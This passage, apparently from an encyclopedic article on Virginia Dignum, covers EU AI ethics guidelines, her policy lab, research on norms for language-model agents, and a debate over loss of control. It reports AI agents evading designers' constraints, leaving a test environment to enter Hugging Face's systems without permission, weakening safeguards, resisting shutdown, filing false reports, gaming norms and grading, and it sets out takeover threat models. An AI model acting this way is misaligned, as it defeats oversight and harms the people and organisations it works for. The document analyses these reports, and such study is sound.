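The most specific report of her influence concerns a section on long-term risks that the group removed. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger and others had drafted the section, which covered risks such as systems becoming independent of people or developing consciousness. Klöver and Fanta reported in *No red lines* that Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if it stayed in. The final text mentions such risks only in a footnote saying that many members considered them unrealistic. The article is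 based on interviews with Metzinger and other members and includes no comment from Dignum. Smuha confirmed that the group was divided over artificial general intelligence and artificial moral agents, but did not say who was on which side.

### Voluntary rules and the role of industry

Klöver and Fanta counted 23 company representatives in the group. Lobbying associations brought the total to 26, half of the members. Only four members were experts in ethics. Metzinger and a colleague from the retailer Zalando had to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included citizen scoring and the automated identification of people by their faces. According to Metzinger, industry representatives pressed to have the term removed, and the final version has no non-negotiable principles. The guidelines are also voluntary. Metzinger called this "ethics washing", meaning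 that companies use debate about ethics to delay or prevent regulation. The digital rights organization Access Now also urged the Commission to recognize the need for red lines.

The director of the lobbying association DIGITALEUROPE, who sat on the group, defended its composition in the association's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), praising the result as the work of a very diverse group. This does not answer the complaint about numbers. Smuha had a better reply to the charge of empty ethics, arguing that the practical questions were there to keep the guidelines from becoming a public relations exercise and that the group had a separate task of advising on regulation.

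Dignum noted in 2022 that the Commission's draft AI Act would turn most of the guidelines' seven requirements into obligations for high-risk systems, which also counts against the idea that the guidelines simply delayed the law. She supported risk-based regulation but criticized the draft for not dealing explicitly with inclusion, non-discrimination and fairness. She also wanted the law to focus on outcomes, arguing that if a system wrongly identifies someone or denies their rights, it does not matter whether the system counts as AI.

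Even Metzinger thought the guidelines were the best in the world on their subject. But in a piece that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted as *Expert commentary*, he called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense, because only humans can be trustworthy. Dignum held a similar view, writing in 2022 that the social side of an AI system, not the artefact, has to take responsibility.

### WASP-HS and the United Nations

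Dignum has also directed WASP-HS, the humanities and social science branch of WASP, according to *The AI agenda*, an interview by the Swedish research institute RISE. The programme supports research groups across Sweden. One maps the legal, social and political forces that shape AI governance, according to Stockholm University's *Research group WASP-HS*. WASP-HS fits the hope Dignum expressed in 2018 of bringing the humanities and social sciences together with engineering, but its findings are the work of the individual groups.

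In late 2023 Dignum joined the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended an international scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue between governments. The body made these recommendations collectively, so her own contribution to them is unclear. She later co-wrote *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2025), which advised the UN on how to set up the panel and the dialogue.

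### The AI Policy Lab

Umeå University announced the AI Policy Lab on January 18, 2024, with Dignum as scientific director. The university said the lab would study how AI policy and society affect each other, give expert advice on regulation and compliance, and hold workshops and training for policymakers, researchers and the public. It would have permanent research staff and offer short fellowships to Umeå researchers from different faculties.

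The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation pays for part of the lab. Dignum, who directs the lab, became a Wallenberg Scholar in 2024 and is senior adviser on AI policy to the Wallenberg Foundations, according to the Deep Learning Indaba. She chairs the Technology Policy Council of the ACM, the largest association of computing professionals. She is no longer a member of the EU and UN expert groups, although her Swedish staff page still lists the UN post as current.

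One of the lab's first large projects was to work out what research AI policy needs. Participants discussed this at a summit in Stockholm in November 2024, and *Roadmap for AI Policy Research* (Dignum, Régis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the priorities they agreed on. They called for policy based on solid evidence, with attention to transparency, accountability, inclusion and the environment. The roadmap is a statement of shared views, and the researchers who wrote it have an interest in more policy research. The lab and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, presented it in June 2025 through a joint network. According to Digital Watch's *WS #288 An AI Policy Research Roadmap for Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Dignum told the session that human choices shape AI, so it is not an inevitable force like the weather.

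The AI Policy Lab also responds to particular policies, and its *Pioneering Research in and for AI Policy* presents two papers on the European Union. In "AI first to purpose first", Dignum, Rachele Carli, Petter Ericson, Tatjana Titareva and Jason Tucker examine the European Commission's "AI First" strategy and argue that it puts speed and economic competitiveness above democratic values and benefit to society. In the second paper, Carli, Titareva and Dignum ask whether the Digital Omnibus, a Commission proposal to simplify digital legislation, would simplify the AI Act or dilute it. Both papers are policy analysis, and their methods are very different from the formal agent models of Utrecht.

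Others in the lab also continue to work on modeling. "Fairness inside and out", by Bertilla Fabris of the lab and Mayesha Tasnim of the University of Amsterdam, outlines a framework for simulating systems that allocate something to the public, including cases where the allocation mechanism itself becomes a barrier. Dignum is not an author, but the subject is close to her earlier work on housing and organ allocation systems.

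## Applying the agent models to AI agents built on language models

By 2025, companies were selling a kind of agent that did not exist when the Utrecht group designed its models. Large language models are programs trained on huge amounts of text, and *agentic AI* refers to systems built on them that plan and act with some independence. A user can ask such a system in plain English to arrange a trip, and it will look for flights, compare prices and pay. In *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025), published in November 2025, Virginia and Frank Dignum compared these systems with ten ideas from agent research. They judged six to be largely missing, including explicit goals, norms and roles, and records of which agents are reliable, and found the other four, such as structured communication and joint planning, only in a weak form. They wanted developers to use older work, including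 OperA and the logic of agent organizations.

Other agent researchers had the same complaint. A few months earlier, Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, had asked whether the industry was reinventing the wheel, given that agent researchers had defined agents by the mid-1990s and had been setting standards for their messages since 1996. Dignum and Dignum partly blamed their own community, which they said had failed to communicate its results.

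### A conventional agent in charge

The starting point is the *belief-desire-intention* design from the 1990s, in which an agent stores its beliefs, desires and intentions separately. Beliefs are its information about the world, desires are the outcomes it is meant to bring about, and intentions are the desires it has committed to pursuing. Because the intentions are explicit, the agent can work out when to give one up, and a person can check whether an action serves the agent's goal. For example, an agent looking for a flight from Amsterdam to Paris can search every route within a certain corridor and then stop, so it never books a flight via Rome.

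A language model has no explicit intentions to check. Suppose a user asks one to book flights to a conference. The first time, it chooses flights that let the user attend every session. The next time, it books the return for the morning of the final day because that ticket is on sale. Dignum and Dignum argued that a wrong action can be worse than no action. An agent that gets stuck asks the user for help, but if it books the wrong flight, other agents may act on the booking, and the user may have to undo many steps.

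They therefore suggested starting with a conventional agent and letting a language model fill in particular steps. For the conference, this could work as follows:

1. The agent adopts the intention that the user attends from the first session to the last.
2. It hands the practical work of searching and booking to the language model.
3. The model proposes a flight.
4. The agent compares the flight with the intention. It rejects a return on the final morning and asks for another, or asks the user if there is none.

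The check in step 4 resembles the glass box approach, since the agent examines the model's output and not its inner workings. The check also works only if someone has stated the goal fully. If nobody told the agent that the user wants to hear the last session, it will accept the cheap ticket too. Dignum and Dignum acknowledged that conventional agents share this weakness, calling them controllable but "limited" because people have to add all their knowledge by hand. The paper includes no experiment showing that the combination would be as controllable as the old agents and as flexible as the new ones.

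They made a similar case for messages with fixed meanings. Suppose you want to avoid a visitor, and your agent asks the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. You want an answer only if the host's agent can look it up. Older agent languages can use separate message types for "tell me if you know" and "find out for me". If the request is in ordinary English, the host's agent may ask the visitor and explain who wants to know.

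### Norms that an agent may break

Dignum and Dignum rejected the simplest way to add norms to an agent, which is to make them constraints it cannot violate, because a norm's importance shows when people decide to break it. For example, everyone accepts that a man may speed to get his partner to hospital when she is about to give birth. Authority also has limits, so a boss can ask a secretary to bring coffee to a meeting but not to the boss's home. OMNI had already allowed for an agent that departs from a protocol in an emergency. Dignum and Dignum doubted that language models would learn such exceptions from data, since justified violations are rare and varied, and most of the data come from Western societies. But rare exceptions are also hard for designers to list, and the paper does not explain how an agent would recognize one that nobody had foreseen.

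In *PAVE*, Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) built agents that try to do this in a simulated town with traffic. A language model scores each situation from 1 to 100 on five factors, including the risk of getting caught and what other people are doing. The decisive factor is legitimacy (ℓ), which depends on whether obeying the rule would cause real harm, whether the violation is as small as possible, and whether there is a lawful alternative. Each agent has a threshold τ, higher for cautious characters, and must obey the rule whenever ℓ < τ. In one example, an agent crosses against a red light because a fire has raised ℓ to 78. The next day, with no fire, ℓ is 18 and the agent waits.

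The team ran three scenarios with four language models. The agents broke rules only with a justification, then went back to obeying them. Human judges found them more plausible than ordinary language-model agents. Without the threshold, the ordinary failures returned. But the threshold is an instruction in a prompt, and the same kind of model assigns the score and applies the rule, so the design lacks the guarantees that Dignum and Dignum wanted. The design also lets a traffic officer's order override even a high legitimacy score, though Dignum and Dignum wanted agents to know when to question an order.

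Exceptions also create loopholes. In a doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), software advisers supervise an agent that learns by trial and error. The advisers represent different stakeholders and argue about whether a norm applies in a given situation. While developing the system, Alcaraz identified a problem he called *norm avoidance*, in which the agent learns to game the norms. For example, an agent that may speed in an emergency could learn to cause an emergency. A hard constraint without exceptions would not have the problem in this form. Alcaraz proposed and tested ways to reduce it.

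### What the tests of explicit norms measured

*Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (Dam, Mahala and colleagues, 2025) describes the system closest to the Dignums' proposal, a design for teams of people and programming agents. A belief-desire-intention agent holds the goals and uses a language model to assess whether a feature is feasible and to write the code. The agent drops goals and filters out plans that would break a norm, and it monitors its own actions. For example, if it starts logging users' internet addresses by mistake, it deletes them. Dam and colleagues had built the core of the individual agent, but norms for whole teams and all the evaluations were still only planned.

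*NormGym* (2026) provides evidence that explicit norms help. This benchmark tests whether agents can finish a task while respecting the norms of the people or agents around them. The norms concern access, procedure, coordination and resource allocation. Most entries have two scores, which appear here as ranges.

| | Finished the task | Finished it within the norms |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that ignores norms | 100% | 0% |
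| Claude Opus 5, the best model tested | 96–97% | 51–55% |
| Language model that knows the norms | 97–100% | 89–91% |
| People | 100% | 88% |

Claude Opus 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, nearly always completed the task but broke a norm in almost half the cases. A language model given the norms did about as well as people. This supports the view that designers should state norms rather than expect a model to infer them. The result is not evidence for the belief-desire-intention design, because a designer can also state norms in a prompt.

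Agents do not always follow the norms in their prompts, though. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) examined language-model agents that do each other favors and so bypass the workflow their designers intended. Telling the agents to send requests only to administrators reduced the rate of favors to 61%, but the agents offered all of these favors without being asked, and the rate of harm stayed at about 45%. Telling each agent to do only its own task worked better. Removing the channel through which the agents could see each other's messages cut the rate of favors from 86% to 20%.

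Enforcement can also go wrong. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated social media marketing, competing chatbots and a shared fishery. Half of the agents in each simulation were bad actors, either prompted to win at all costs or trained on unrelated bad material, such as insecure code. All agents knew the norms and could report violations, and in the simplest version, any report removed the agent it named. The models trained on bad material filed false reports against competitors, although nobody had taught them to. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones.

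Ye and Steinhardt then kept a running estimate of each agent's reliability and increased the penalties for repeated false reports. Their best mechanism removed half as many good agents at the same rate of removing bad ones. This result is good evidence that reputation, one of the ideas that Dignum and Dignum found missing from agentic AI, is useful. OMNI also had an agent in a police role, but its designers built that agent to be trusted, whereas Ye and Steinhardt had the harder problem of getting agents to police each other.

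Most of these results concern behavior. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) points out that research on norms in groups of language-model agents has rarely measured what the agents expect of each other. An agent that waits at a red light because the others are waiting can't be distinguished by its behavior from one that treats waiting as a duty until the others start to cross. Its remedy is to ask each agent privately, in every round, what it expects others to do and what it thinks they approve of. This matters for the Dignums' argument because they value norms partly for the expectations that norms create.

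### A team that organized itself

*Agentifying Agentic AI* also describes agentic systems as fragile in long tasks, with rudimentary memory and shallow coordination. Events in 2026 made much of that description outdated. During cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, agents discovered that they could communicate through shared infrastructure. According to Fortunato's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* (2026), about 1,200 agents eventually took part and exchanged tens of thousands of messages. They built on each other's discoveries and got around some of their designers' constraints. Agents eventually left their test environment and entered the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

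Fredrikzon (2026) describes how the agents developed roles in *Lidelselösa AI-agenter i suggestiv dialog*, an essay in the Swedish magazine *Respons*. Leading agents handed their plans to "successors", and "recruiters" urged agents with few resources left to take on risky work for the group. Some agents weighed whether to sacrifice themselves because a coordinator expected it.

This coordination was hardly shallow, but it supports the other half of the Dignums' case. The agents formed an organization whose goals and rules no designer had written, and in 2002 Dignum and her colleagues had warned that such emergent behavior is hard to manage from outside. It is less clear that their models would have prevented it. The agents were already evading constraints, so somebody would have had to monitor and enforce any further norms. OperA also offered no way to tell in advance which of the agents'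 own agreements would be dangerous.

### The dispute over loss of control

Journalists from at least five countries asked Dignum about AI "taking control" that September. She published her answers as *No, AI will not kill us all* (2026) on her blog, *Thinking in Public*. She wrote that hacking and acquiring resources require computing power, money and access rights, all of which people grant. If an organization gives agents broad permissions without oversight and something goes wrong, that is a failure of governance. She compared an agent without limits to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and family as a result.

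She dismissed percentage estimates of the risk of human extinction as personal beliefs. A real estimate would need a model of the process, comparable cases and data to check it against, and none of these exist. She saw the realistic danger as a legitimate task running out of control, as automated trading did in the "flash crash" of 2010. She also wanted more attention to harm that has already happened. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an automated system led to false fraud accusations against tens of thousands of families. People had deployed it without oversight or a way to appeal.

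Speed is secondary in this view. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including chief executives, signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI development. Dignum responded with the essay *Pacing is not direction* (2026). In her September essay, she uses cars to explain what she means by direction. Engineers can build a car that reaches 300 km/h, and society can still enforce a limit of 30 km/h in front of a school. Such a rule governs how people use a technology, however fast it develops. In *The AI Paradox*, her 2026 book for general readers, she argues that the more AI can do, the more human abilities matter.

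Agent research supports only part of Dignum's position. The idea that an agent needs explicit limits comes directly from that research, and she cited the workshops on agents and norms that Frank Dignum started in 1996. But she overstated the case when she wrote that the agents community had understood and "addressed" the problem of goals without constraints for thirty years. The Utrecht papers assumed that outside agents could break norms, but they report no tests with such agents. *Agentifying Agentic AI* adds that nobody can guarantee what a language model will do. If that is right, a company's agents may cross even clearly stated limits. Her argument about percentages does not depend on agent research, and her demand that companies answer for their systems comes from her work on responsible AI.

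Some leading researchers think the danger is much greater. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, has warned for years of a serious risk of an AI takeover. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Imagining the Digital Future's *The story of AI might be this* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, who all helped create modern AI, have also said that advanced systems could escape human control. It cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,000 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5%.

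Dignum is right that such a survey collects opinions. She also noted that the people who give these figures often have a professional or commercial stake in the answer. O'Callahan, who signed the July statement, replied to similar suspicions in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knew among the signatories was sincere, though sincere people can be wrong. The bigger difficulty for Dignum is that if nobody can estimate the probability of extinction, nobody can show that it is negligible, yet the title of her essay flatly denies that extinction will happen.

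Her essay also attributes reports of models "scheming" or resisting shutdown to constructed tests that prompt the behavior. That does not explain all of OpenAI's 2026 disclosures, which included agents that exceeded their instructions or weakened safeguards during real work. Her best reply is that in every case someone first gave the system access to computers, the internet or money. This is true, and it identifies people who could have acted differently. But OpenAI's agents used the access people had given them to get more, and entered Hugging Face's systems without its permission. Christiano's argument requires only a goal that differs from what people wanted, as in the story of Midas, and not a machine with a will of its own.

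The reply also doesn't explain how people would notice that they had granted too much. Fortunato expects control to erode through small decisions that are each reasonable. When an agent does well, its owner gives it more tools and checks it less often, and companies that hold back fall behind their competitors. He adds that liability law depends on identifying an actor, an action and a harm, which is hard when the cause is spread over thousands of interactions between agents.

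Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, suggest that agents could help hold one another to account. One agent would explain what it did, and another would question the explanation and then demand a correction or impose a sanction. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments. Dignum and Dignum similarly hoped that agents could become "accountable members of human–AI collectives". This is hard to reconcile with Virginia Dignum's 2022 position that only people and organizations can take responsibility, but the two views are compatible if an agent's explanation serves as evidence about which people to hold responsible.

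Both kinds of accountability mostly apply after something has happened. They can make companies more careful beforehand, and Dignum also wants limits and oversight in place before anyone deploys an agent. But a takeover like the one Christiano fears might leave nobody with the power to demand an explanation.
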